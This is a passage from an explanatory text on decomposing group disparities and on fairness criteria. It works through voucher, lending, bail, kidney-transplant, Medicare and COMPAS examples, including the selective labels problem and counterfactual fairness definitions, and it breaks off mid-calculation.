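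These steps help show where a gap comes from, but some would be bad policy. Drawing lots lowers the rate of finding a home in S = 0 from 54% to 50% and helps nobody in S = 1. Abolishing vouchers hurts both groups. Giving vouchers by lottery to 40% of all families would cut the gap to −16 percentage points, but if the groups are the same size, the share of all families who find a home would fall from about 41% to 38%.

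The amount of the gap attributed to prevalence also depends on which group's rate the agency changes. Raising the rate in S = 1 to 50% narrows the gap by 5 points, because a voucher adds 25 points in that group. Lowering the rate in S = 0 to 30% narrows it by 8 points, because a voucher adds 40 points there.

### College degrees and adult income

Yu and Elwert applied the decomposition to the gap in adult income between people from richer and poorer families, with college graduation in place of the voucher. Their data cover 2,008 Americans who were aged 14 to 17 in 1979 and finished high school. They compared people whose parents were in the top 40% by income with those whose parents were in the bottom 40%, and ranked everyone by their average income from ages 35 to 44.

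People from poorer families ended up 21 percentiles lower in income on average. Only 9% of them had graduated from college by age 29, compared with 34% of people from richer families. Yet equal graduation rates would have closed only about 15% of the income gap. Nearly 90% of it was baseline, the difference that would remain if nobody had graduated.

A degree raised a person's income by an estimated 11 to 15 percentiles. Multiplying that by the 25-point difference in graduation rates gives about 3 or 4 percentiles, so this large difference explains only a small part of the 21-percentile income gap. The average benefit of a degree did not differ detectably between the two groups, so the effect component was close to zero.

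Selection worked in the opposite direction and reduced the gap by around 7%. Among people from richer families, those who stood to gain most from a degree were somewhat less likely to get one, while among people from poorer families they were slightly more likely. Yu and Elwert suggest that richer students go to college partly because it is expected of them, while poorer students more often go to earn more. The selection effect is their least secure result. It was statistically significant with machine-learning models but not with conventional regressions, and the tendency among poorer students was too small to distinguish from zero.

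All the estimates assume that graduates and non-graduates were comparable after adjustment for parental education, test scores, expectations and many other background measures. The prevalence result seems fairly robust to violations of this assumption. An unmeasured factor would have to be about three times as strong as students' own educational expectations to reduce it to zero.

### Equal rates or equal treatment of similar families

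A gap like the one in the voucher example can arise even if nobody in the housing market considers S. Suppose that landlords consider only whether a family has a reference from a previous landlord. In S = 0, 75% of families have one, compared with 25% in S = 1. Without a voucher, 35% of families with a reference and 15% of those without one find a home. A voucher raises both rates by 40 percentage points. The caseworker grants vouchers to 60% of families with a reference and 20% of those without one.

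Averaged over each group, 30% of families in S = 0 and 20% in S = 1 would find a home without a voucher, while 50% and 30% receive one. These rates match the original example, and the outcome gap is again −18 points. Here, though, both the caseworker and the landlords treat families with the same reference alike, so the whole gap comes from a difference in X.

Deleting S from the file would change nothing, because the caseworker already ignores it. A representation independent of S would equalise the voucher rates and cut the gap to −10, but it would have to hide or alter the information about references. If the agency replaced each family's standing with its rank within its own group and granted vouchers to the top 40% of each group, a family without a reference would have a 20% chance of a voucher in S = 1 and no chance in S = 0. The agency could avoid treating similar families differently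 by ignoring references and granting vouchers to 40% of all families. This would not reduce the vouchers' total benefit in this example, because a voucher helps all families equally, but it would discard useful information where references predict who will benefit.

Whether to equalise rates overall or only among similar families depends on which differences in X should count. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls those differences "allowable". His example is a doctor deciding whether to intensify treatment for high blood pressure. The decision should depend on the patient's blood pressure, diabetes, age and sex, but not on education or private insurance. Equalising decisions in this sense means giving each Black patient a treatment decision drawn at random from those made for white patients with the same allowable features. The difference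 in blood-pressure control between Black and white patients six months later is the disparity that would remain under equitable treatment decisions.

A feature can be a legitimate basis for a decision without justifying a difference in outcomes. A doctor should take diabetes into account, but Jackson argues that a health system might still count worse results among diabetic patients as part of the disparity, because good care can respond to diabetes. Similarly, if families in S = 1 lack landlord references because landlords turned them away in the past, a caseworker who relies on references passes on that discrimination, even if she applies her rule consistently.

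The choice can make a large difference to the result. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) compares the wages of Black and white American men in their early forties. The gap in the logarithm of wages was −0.41, so Black men earned about 34% less. With the same distribution of teenage test scores as white men, the estimated gap would have been −0.14, or about 13%. Equalising scores only among men from similar childhood circumstances would have left a larger gap of roughly −0.22, or 20%, because Black men more often grew up poor and would have kept the lower scores that go with poverty. The estimate of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the difference between the two estimates is uncertain.

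Yu and Elwert found the same pattern for college. Equalising graduation rates among people with the same high-school test scores would have closed only 3% to 6% of the income gap, while equalising them overall would have closed 15%. The first change would have closed less of the gap because people from richer families had higher scores and would still have graduated more often.

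## How can one tell whether the same decision leads to different outcomes for different groups?

In the voucher examples so far, each family's chance of finding a home under either decision was known. A real agency has to estimate those chances from its records, whose contents depend on past caseworkers' decisions.

Suppose that loan applicants' chances of repaying range evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. A loan officer judges each applicant's chance accurately, but she approves anyone above 0.5 in group S = 0 and only people above 0.7 in group S = 1. Approved borrowers in S = 0 have chances between 0.5 and 1, so 75% of them repay. In S = 1, approved borrowers have chances between 0.7 and 1, so 85% repay.

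The lender's files contain the decisions and the repayments but not the officer's estimates. The group itself makes no difference to repayment, but an analyst who fits the outcome model to these files will estimate P(Y = 1 | H = 1, S) as 0.75 for S = 0 and 0.85 for S = 1, and may conclude that approval leads to better outcomes for S = 1. If the lender then approves more people from S = 0 to offset this apparent advantage, it will help the group that the officer already favoured.

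Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The outcome exists in the data only for people who received a particular decision, and nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could calculate several gaps from the same files, and none of them matches the truth:

| Calculation | S = 0 | S = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment among approved applicants | 75% | 85% | +10 |
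| Repayment, counting every refusal as a failure to repay | 37.5% | 25.5% | −12 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Truth: repayment if everyone got a loan | 50% | 50% | 0 |

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves a general version of the top row, which it calls bias reversal. In its main example, police officers search pedestrians who seem likely to be carrying contraband, relying partly on impressions they never write down. Biased officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, so their searches of Black pedestrians include more people who are carrying nothing. An algorithm trained on the results then predicts a lower risk for that group, and the prediction falls further as the officers' bias increases.

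The direction depends on what the analyst trains the algorithm to predict. Rambachan and Roth show that an algorithm inherits the bias if it predicts the officers' decisions, or if the analyst treats everyone the officers did not search as innocent, as in the two middle rows. Reversal also depends on the loan officer's impressions being unwritten. If the officer's estimates were in the file, an analyst could compare applicants with the same estimate and would find no difference between the groups.

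### The outcome test

Economists use the same repayment rates to study the officer instead of the borrowers. This is the outcome test, which goes back to Gary Becker. If approved borrowers in S = 1 repay more often, the officer probably held them to a higher standard and should lower it. This is correct in the lending example. The figures of 75% and 85% can support opposite policies, depending on whether the analyst attributes the difference to the officer or to what happens after the loan.

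The outcome test can also fail because it compares average repayment rates, which depend on how far approved borrowers are above the bar as well as on where the bar is. Suppose that chances of repayment in S = 1 range from 0 to 0.8, and the officer sets the bar at 0.6 for that group and 0.5 for S = 0. Approved borrowers in S = 1 then repay at 70%, against 75% in S = 0. The test suggests that she favours S = 1, although she holds that group to a higher standard. Economists call this the inframarginality problem.

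Comparing only borrowers who just cleared the bar would solve this problem, since they repay at 50% in S = 0 and 60% in S = 1. But Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that a test at the margin misses accurate statistical discrimination. Suppose the officer uses one bar of 0.5 but bases her estimate half on a noisy signal and half on the group average, which is 0.6 in S = 0 and 0.4 in S = 1. An applicant with a signal of 0.5 gets an estimate of 0.55 and a loan in S = 0, but an estimate of 0.45 and a refusal in S = 1. If her estimates are right on average, borrowers at the margin repay at 50% in both groups, so the test detects no discrimination. Yet an applicant who would have repaid is less likely to get a loan in S = 1 than in S = 0.

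### Observing a decision and setting it

The probability P(Y = 1 | H = 1, S) describes people whom an official chose. To learn whether the same decision works equally well for both groups, the agency needs to know what would happen if everyone received that decision, regardless of the official's judgement. Statisticians write this as P(Y = 1 | do(H = 1), S). In the lending example, the first probability differs by 10 points between the groups, while the second is the same for both.

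The choice of which families get vouchers can distort the comparison, even though the agency could also record outcomes for the families it refuses. Suppose that half the families in each group have a relative who can help them find a flat. Without a voucher, 40% of these families and 10% of the others find a home. A voucher raises each rate by 40 percentage points in both groups. In S = 0, the caseworker ignores whether a family has such a relative and grants vouchers to half of each kind of family. In S = 1, she wants more reassurance, so she grants them to 80% of families with such a relative and 20% of those without.

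| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Found a home with a voucher | 65% | 74% |
| Found a home without a voucher | 25% | 16% |
| Apparent effect | 40 points | 58 points |
| True effect | 40 points | 40 points |

An agency that did not record relatives would conclude that vouchers help families in S = 1 more. It would also overestimate how much harder life is for families in S = 1 who are refused a voucher.

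An analyst can recover the true effects from ordinary records if two conditions hold. The first, already required for the decision effect, is that nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. Statisticians call this no unmeasured confounding, and a caseworker's unrecorded information can easily violate it. The second is that some families of each kind received each decision. The lending example fails this second condition because nobody in S = 1 with a chance below 0.7 ever got a loan, and more years of files from the same officer would not help.

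Allocating vouchers by lottery satisfies both conditions. An agency that doesn't want to allocate every voucher this way could hold a lottery among borderline families only, but it would then learn the effect only for them. It would also need a large sample to compare effects between groups. With two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a 10-point difference between groups therefore takes about four times as many families as detecting a 10-point effect overall.

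### Lenient and strict judges

Where a lender cannot decide applications at random, the rota that assigns them to officers may have a similar effect. Suppose the lender assigns applicants at random to two officers, both biased against S = 1 but one more lenient than the other.

| Officer | Group | Bar | Approved | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | S = 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Strict | S = 1 | 0.7 | 30% | 85% |
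| Lenient | S = 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| Lenient | S = 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 70% |

In both groups, approving another 10% of the applicants lowers the repayment rate by 5 points. If that line continues to an approval rate of 100%, the repayment rate is 50% in both S = 0 and S = 1, which is correct. The lender has learned what would happen if it approved everyone, although neither officer did.

Once the lender knows the overall rate, it can also work out how each officer treats people who would repay:

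share of would-be repayers approved = approval rate × repayment rate among the approved ÷ overall repayment rate

For the strict officer, this gives 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 75% in S = 0 and 0.3 × 0.85 / 0.5 = 51% in S = 1. The same calculation for people who would not repay gives 25% and 9%.

Arnold and colleagues used this method to study 595,186 bail cases that 268 judges heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the outcome is misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. Detained defendants can do neither, so the effect of release on misconduct is the rate at which defendants would commit misconduct if released. A rota assigned judges to shifts, so which judge heard a case was close to random.

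Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among those released, Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested, but this comparison leaves out the defendants whom judges detained (the selective labels problem). Arnold and colleagues therefore used the differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how often each group would miss court or be rearrested if a judge released everyone. After adjustment for court and time, the gap in release rates was 6.8 points. They attribute 4.2 points of it to judges treating Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently, and the other 2.6 to a difference in misconduct risk between the groups.

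Adjusting for the defendant's criminal record and type of charge would have reduced the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points. But this adjustment can hide discrimination, because a judge who relies on a criminal record passes on any bias in the policing that produced it.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring the same decision's outcome in both groups. Its weak point is the extrapolation, because no judge in New York released everyone and the line may bend beyond the most lenient ones. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through release. The assignment of judges passed a statistical test for randomness, though by a smaller margin for Black defendants (p = 0.10) than for white ones (p = 0.30). Re-arrests also partly reflect policing, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that they hold discrimination outside the judges' decisions fixed.

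### Fairness corrections on incomplete records

A lender without a rota might buy a better score and adjust its cut-offs until both groups do equally well in the records. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that this can leave the disadvantaged group worse off even if the score is accurate.

Even a new score that measures every applicant's chance of repaying exactly can lead to unequal approval rates if a lender sets its cut-offs using the strict officer's files. The lender wants applicants who would repay to have the same chance of approval in both groups, so it sets the cut-offs so that 75% of past borrowers who repaid would pass in each group. The cut-offs are 0.66 in S = 0 and 0.79 in S = 1. Among all applicants who would repay, however, 56% pass in S = 0 and only 38% in S = 1. The officer had refused applicants in S = 1 with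 chances between 0.5 and 0.7, so those who would have repaid were missing from the lender's data, and it set the cut-off for S = 1 too high.

Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among people who had been stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated that, among all innocent people in the city, the model would still target 11% of white people, but 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

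These estimates give more weight to records of the kinds of people whom the police rarely stopped relative to their numbers in the city. A lender could do the same if it kept the applications it refused. The method requires that there be no unmeasured confounding, and it cannot reconstruct kinds of people who never appear in the data. For stop-and-frisk, it also assumes that residents of a given race and precinct resemble, in every other recorded respect, the people of that race whom the police stopped there, even in the reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, because the police stop people who look suspicious to them, so the city-wide percentages are best read as an illustration.

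These results differ from bias reversal, in which biased records make an algorithm more favourable to the disadvantaged group, because the studies make different assumptions about what the records omit. Rambachan and Roth consider officials who act on unrecorded impressions, which distort the predictions. Kallus and Zhou mainly consider records that contain everything relevant, so the predictions are right but the error rates used to correct them are wrong. Real records may have both problems, and an agency cannot assume that they cancel out. Kallus and Zhou identify one case in which the correction would still work. If past officials had refused people in S = 1 at random, without regard to anything else about them, the approved borrowers would still represent their group.

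### When the recorded outcome is biased

All of these methods treat the recorded outcome as the true one. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the outcome of interest from the measured outcome. For example, an employer cares about productivity but has only performance reviews to measure it.

Suppose an employer hires people by lottery, and 60% of recruits in each group are productive. Managers give good reviews to 90% of productive workers in group S = 0 but only 75% in group S = 1. They also give good reviews to 10% of unproductive workers in both groups. As a result, 58% of recruits in S = 0 get good reviews, compared with 49% in S = 1. The employer still sees this 9-point gap in outcomes even though the lottery removed every bias in hiring.

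Rambachan and colleagues argue that a well-meaning employer should still use such data, as long as the reviews contain some information about productivity, and should allow for the bias when deciding whom to hire. But the employer has to know roughly how large the bias is, which it can't learn from the reviews. It would need another measure, such as sales or output, that doesn't depend on the managers' judgement.

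### Comparing people who already hold a voucher

The studies of American voucher holders hold the decision constant because everyone in them received a voucher. Ellen and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic recipients were slower to lease homes. This finding is therefore better evidence about the housing market than a comparison of all low-income families would be.

Comparing recipients' success rates still does not isolate the effect of the same decision, because recipients are people who applied, waited and were approved by an agency, and agencies may have selected differently in each group. If caseworkers gave vouchers only to those S = 1 families who seemed certain to use them, that group's success rate would look too high, as the repayment rate did. The older national study and the Chicago study found no disadvantage for Black recipients. Selection of this kind could explain that,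 but so could a real absence of disadvantage in those places and years.

A study of recipients alone also can't show what the voucher added, because it doesn't follow similar families who were refused. Some housing agencies use lotteries to decide who gets a place on an oversubscribed waiting list. Researchers could estimate the effect of a voucher in each group by comparing that group's lottery winners with its losers, counting homes found without a subsidy.

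### Taking race out of the kidney formula

Doctors in the United States recently stopped using race to calculate a score that affects who gets a kidney transplant. The score, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and lower values mean worse function. Doctors calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Patients can start earning waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. The older formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex, so Black patients reached 20 later.

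Researchers can calculate eGFR with and without the race term for the same patient, so the formula's effect on eligibility is mostly a matter of arithmetic. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* reports that, in one group of Black patients, leaving out the term lowered eGFR by 4.8 units on average and brought forward the median date of reaching an eGFR of 20 by 1.9 years. Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) reports that Chi Chu and colleagues found a median delay of only half a year in a different set of patients.

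Chu and colleagues also found that after patients reached the threshold, Black patients' eGFR fell by a median of 6.4 units a year and white patients' by 4.2. At those rates, a fall from 20 to 10 takes 1.6 years for a Black patient and 2.4 for a white one. Both become eligible at the same eGFR, but the Black patient has less time to get a transplant before needing dialysis. Even with the race term removed, 28.7% of Black patients reached kidney failure and needed dialysis or a transplant within three years, compared with 20.5% of white patients. Chu and colleagues doubt that a better formula can close this gap, and suggest making patients eligible according to their risk of kidney failure instead.

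A smaller study found less of a difference. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that, under a race-free creatinine formula, 350 Black patients averaged 23 months to reach kidney failure and 122 white patients averaged 22. Under a formula that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, the averages were 21 months for Black patients and 26 for white patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few patients the study could have missed a moderate one. Still, it suggests that the size of the remaining gap depends on which race-free formula hospitals choose.

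Before a patient can join the waiting list, a doctor usually has to refer them to a kidney specialist. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a study of Stanford's health system, which adopted a race-free eGFR formula in December 2021. Over the next two years, Black patients' eGFR values fell as expected, but their rate of referral to specialists did not change. However, most patients in such a system are far from needing a transplant, so referrals among the sickest could have changed without noticeably affecting the overall rate.

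The national transplant network banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before and after the ban. The figures for transplants within a year include only kidneys from deceased donors, and cover patients listed in the year before or the year after the ban.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of new listings | 29.3% | 30.1% |
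| Black patients listed before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Black share of transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Transplant within a year of listing, Black patients | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| Transplant within a year of listing, white patients | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Transplant within a year of listing, Asian patients | 18.0% | 21.3% |

Black patients' chance of a transplant within a year rose by 3.2 percentage points, 2 points more than white patients' chance. But Asian patients gained as much as Black patients, although the old race term had never applied to them, so something else was evidently raising transplant rates. The total number of transplants grew by 11%. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group, so Li does not credit the new formula with the decline among Black patients.

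In the "before" column, Black patients on the list were already more likely than white patients to get a transplant within a year. This doesn't show that they faced no disadvantage, because the list leaves out everyone whom the formula or a missing referral had kept off it. The higher rate may also partly reflect late listing, since many Black patients joined after starting dialysis, when they may already have built up waiting time.

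A second policy also complicates the before-and-after comparison. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, from 5 January 2023 hospitals could backdate a Black candidate's waiting time to when a race-free formula would first have given an eGFR of 20 or less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, and that the transplant rate among Black patients rose at once by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. HealthDay (2026) describes the study, whose lead author is Rohan Khazanchi, as quasi-experimental. An immediate jump is stronger evidence of a policy's effect than a slow rise, because other trends rarely change so suddenly. But this policy used race to repair past harm, so the jump is not evidence about removing race from a score.

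Not everyone with the same entitlement benefited from it. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide received a change in waiting time over the following year, though many of the others may not have qualified. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers only eligible patients at one hospital. Of these 274 patients, 109 received extra time, 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove their case, and another 35 had died or left the list.

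The kidney data therefore provide strong evidence of how the formula affected eligibility but much weaker evidence of how it affected transplants. The two-year comparison combines the effects of the new formula, the backdated waiting time and a general rise in transplants, and none was randomly assigned.

### Medicare at 65

Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65. People just over 65 are much like people just under it, apart from the insurance, so a sudden change at that age probably comes from Medicare. *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, on telephone surveys from 2010 to 2018 and estimated the change at 65 separately for white, Black and Hispanic people.

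As with vouchers, giving everyone a benefit changes the outcome gap by the difference between its effects on the groups. Just before age 65, the share who had gone without seeing a doctor in the past year because of the cost was 17.9 percentage points higher among Hispanic respondents than among white ones. At 65, that share fell by 7 points among Hispanic respondents, 5 among Black respondents and 3 among white respondents, which narrowed the gap between Hispanic and white respondents by 4 points.

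The researchers also found that nearly all of the narrowing came from differences between groups within the same region. Little of it could therefore be explained by Medicare mattering more in the South, where a larger share of Black Americans live. In the South, the share who couldn't afford a doctor fell by 12 points among Hispanic respondents and 3 among white ones, while elsewhere it fell by 3 points in both groups.

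This design isolates the effect of becoming eligible quite well for people around 65, provided nothing else important changes at that birthday. Many people were already insured, though, so not everyone who became eligible gained insurance. At 65 the insured share rose by 6.3 percentage points among white respondents, 9.2 among Black respondents and 15 among Hispanic respondents. Dividing the fall in cost problems by the rise in insurance gives 0.48, 0.54 and 0.47. In each group, about 50 fewer people went without a doctor because of cost for every 100 who gained insurance.

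So Medicare may have narrowed the gap because more Hispanic people lacked insurance beforehand, not because insurance helped each of them more. The division assumes that Medicare reduced cost problems only by covering uninsured people, but Medicare may also have given people who were already insured a better plan. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out moderate differences between the groups.

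## Which fairness criteria detect the remaining gap?

Suppose an auditor checks a housing agency that gives vouchers to 40% of each group, while families in group S = 1 still find homes less often. The auditor's fairness criterion determines whether they notice this gap. Most well-known criteria compare decisions, so an agency can pass them while a large gap in outcomes remains.

### Criteria that use only the records

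Demographic parity of decisions requires both groups to receive vouchers at the same rate. It uses only the decision and the group:

P(H = 1 | S = 1) = P(H = 1 | S = 0)

Conditional parity makes the same comparison among people who share the features L that the agency accepts as grounds for a decision, such as income:

P(H = 1 | S = 1, L) = P(H = 1 | S = 0, L)

Parity of outcomes uses the outcome and the group and ignores the decision. Ravishankar and colleagues make it the aim of their method:

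P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0)

Equalised odds and predictive parity use all three variables. Equalised odds compares decisions among people with the same outcome, while predictive parity compares outcomes among people who received the favourable decision:

equalised odds: P(H = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) = P(H = 1 | Y = y, S = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | H = 1, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | H = 1, S = 0)

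The best-known conflict between fairness criteria concerns COMPAS, a reoffending-risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used when setting bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected that the score's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. The chapter from Stanford MSE 125 recalculates the figures, using a "high risk" label in place of H. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants had the label, so it violates equalised odds. Northpointe, the company that built the score, replied that the label meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with the label, 65.0% of Black defendants and 59.5% of white defendants reoffended, which comes close to predictive parity.

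Both calculations are right, and better engineering could not have reconciled them. Four rates are tied together in any group:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The base rate is the share of defendants who reoffend, which is 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants. Precision is the share of labelled people who reoffend. If 60% of reoffenders in each group were labelled and precision were 62% in each, the false positive rates would still be 40% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants.

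The same difference in base rates complicates demographic parity. The Stanford chapter objects that equal rates of high-risk labels would require scoring one group lower than the data warrant, and that other people would be harmed if more defendants reoffended after release. The usual reply is that the base rates may result from injustice, such as unequal policing. The chapter treats this disagreement as a question of values that statistics cannot settle.

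### Criteria that use what would have happened

Equalised odds makes sense for a prediction that does not affect what it predicts, but a voucher affects whether a family finds a home. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail. The tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so the school tutors only boys, and 20 boys who would have failed now pass. The model had flagged 20 of the 80 boys who pass as likely to fail, a false positive rate of 25%. For girls the rate is zero. The model violates equalised odds because the tutoring worked, even though it correctly predicted which boys and girls would fail without a tutor.

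Coston and colleagues therefore compare people by what would have happened without the intervention. Write Y(0) for a family's outcome if the agency refuses a voucher, and Y(1) for its outcome if the agency grants one. Applied to decisions, their criterion, counterfactual equalised odds, is

P(H = 1 | Y(0) = y, S = 1) = P(H = 1 | Y(0) = y, S = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) adds an approximate version, which allows the groups' error rates to differ by up to a chosen amount.

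Coston and colleagues tested the distinction on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline. They trained a model to predict whether someone would report a family again within six months if the county did not investigate. The model seemed to treat Black and white families unequally when judged against what actually happened, because the county investigated Black families more often and investigations lowered the risk of another report. When they adjusted for the investigations, the model's predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The adjustment assumes no unmeasured confounding.

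Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that Y(0) tells only half the story, because two families that would both fail without a voucher may respond to one differently. They sort people by both potential outcomes at once. A family might find a home either way, only with a voucher, only without one, or not at all. Statisticians call these four types principal strata. Principal fairness requires equal decision rates within each:

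P(H = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), S = 1) = P(H = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), S = 0)

"Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making" gives an example in which judges detain 80% of the defendants who would offend whatever the judge decides, and 50% of those who would offend only if released. Principal fairness holds because judges detain each of the four types of defendant at the same rate in groups A and B. But group A has more defendants of the first type, so among everyone who would offend if released, judges detain 66% in A and 62% in B. This violates counterfactual equalised odds. Overall, judges detain 50% of defendants in A and 50% commit a new crime, compared with 44% and 40% in B.

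Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, replace the strata with something an agency can estimate, the decision effect for people with given features. Writing it as Δ, benefit fairness requires

P(H = 1 | Δ = δ, S = 1) = P(H = 1 | Δ = δ, S = 0) for every δ

If a voucher would help two families equally, as far as the agency can tell from their files, both families should have the same chance of getting one.

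### The voucher example

In the basic example, a voucher adds 40 percentage points to any family's chance of finding a home. Without a voucher, 30% of families in S = 0 and 20% in S = 1 find a home. We assume that a voucher never prevents a family from finding a home, and that the agency assigns vouchers by lottery within each group. Then 40% of families in each group need a voucher to find a home. For each rate, the table gives the value in S = 1 minus the value in S = 0, in percentage points.

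| Criterion | Rate compared | Vouchers for 50% of S = 0, 30% of S = 1 | Vouchers for 40% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Vouchers, all families | −20 | 0 |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Vouchers, families who would find no home without one | −20 | 0 |
| Principal fairness | Vouchers, families who need one to find a home | −20 | 0 |
| Benefit fairness | Vouchers, families with the same decision effect | −20 | 0 |
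| Equalised odds | Vouchers, families who found a home | −14 | +6 |
| Predictive parity | Homes, families with a voucher | −10 | −10 |
| Parity of outcomes | Homes, all families | −18 | −10 |

Once the agency equalises vouchers, it passes the top four tests, three of which use potential outcomes or effects. These tests compare who gets a voucher, and the families in S = 1 who find no home either way do not count against the agency. Conditional parity has the same limitation. In the earlier case where the landlords and the caseworker considered only references, it held throughout even though the outcome gap was −18.

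Equalised odds detects a gap after the change, but its direction is misleading. Fewer families in S = 1 find homes without help, so a larger share of those with homes had vouchers. An auditor might read the +6 as favouritism towards S = 1.

Predictive parity detects the landlords' behaviour directly in this example because the lottery makes voucher holders representative of their group. When an official chooses the recipients, the same comparison can suggest that the wrong group is disadvantaged, as it did with the biased loan officer.

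Parity of decisions and parity of outcomes cannot both hold here, because b, the outcome gap without vouchers, is not zero. The outcome gap is ac + b, where c is the decision gap. Parity of decisions makes c zero, which leaves an outcome gap of b. Parity of outcomes needs c = −b/a, which is 10/40, or a 25-point preference for S = 1. If the voucher's effect differed between groups, the two parities could both hold by chance. For example, a voucher that helped S = 1 by 25 points more than S = 0 would close the gap if both groups received vouchers at a rate of 40%.

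One objection to parity of outcomes is that it makes the agency responsible for landlords' decisions. An agency could also satisfy it by helping families in S = 0 less, without housing any more families in S = 1. Defenders of the criterion can answer that no other test in the table reliably shows whether the disadvantaged group is still worse off, and that an agency can measure the gap without promising to close it.

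### Asking only for what the agency can change

Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, take up the problem of responsibility with two constraints. For the first, moderation breaking, they split the expected outcome into three parts:

E[Y | H, S, X] = f(S, X) + g(H, S, X) + h(H, X)

The agency can't influence f. It can influence h, which does not depend on the group. The part g covers the ways in which the effect of a decision varies with the group, and the constraint requires its average to be nearly equal:

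(E[g | S = 1] − E[g | S = 0])² ≤ ε

The agency then chooses whichever policy meeting this limit has the best outcomes. In the basic voucher example, f is 30 − 10S, h is 40H and g is zero, so every policy meets the limit, including the original one with its 18-point gap.

A harder problem is that the data do not determine the split between f, g and h. Suppose a voucher adds 40 points in S = 0 but only 25 in S = 1. If h = 40H, g is −15 for voucher holders in S = 1, and exact equality requires giving that group no vouchers. If h = 25H, g is +15 for voucher holders in S = 0, and exact equality instead requires giving that group none. Gultchin and colleagues note that f and h can be zero, in which case the constraint becomes parity of outcomes. They fit the three parts with a neural network and let the user choose ε, so an agency would need to check which split the fit had produced.

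Their other constraint, equal benefit, compares each person's outcome under the new policy with their outcome under the old one. The distribution of the change has to be the same in both groups:

P(Y_new − Y_old ≤ z | S = 1) = P(Y_new − Y_old ≤ z | S = 0) for every z

Equalising vouchers fails this test because it raises the rate of finding a home by 4 points in S = 1 and lowers it by 4 in S = 0. Any policy that passes must leave the outcome gap at −18. The test is therefore useless to an agency trying to reduce the gap, but Gultchin and colleagues propose it for cases where the existing differences are legitimate, such as tax relief for working mothers, or where the aim is only to avoid making things worse. Nobody observes the same person under both policies, so they can only bound the distribution, and they must assume normality to do so.

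### Surgery for the sickest

Principal fairness and benefit fairness agree in the voucher example because every family has the same expected benefit. Plecko and Bareinboim built a hypothetical case in which the two conflict.

A hospital can operate on half of its cancer patients, whose severity runs from 0 to 1. For both sexes, surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by a third of the severity, so a patient at 0.6 gains 20 percentage points. Men tend to be sicker, with severity w having density 2w among men and 2(1 − w) among women. The hospital operates on everyone above 0.5. Patients with the same expected benefit have the same severity and so get the same treatment, which satisfies benefit fairness.

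Three quarters of the men are above 0.5 but only a quarter of the women, so women are 50 points less likely to have surgery. Among the patients whom surgery would actually save, the share who get it is

men: ∫ from ½ to 1 of w · 2w dw ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of w · 2w dw = 1 − (½)³ = 7/8

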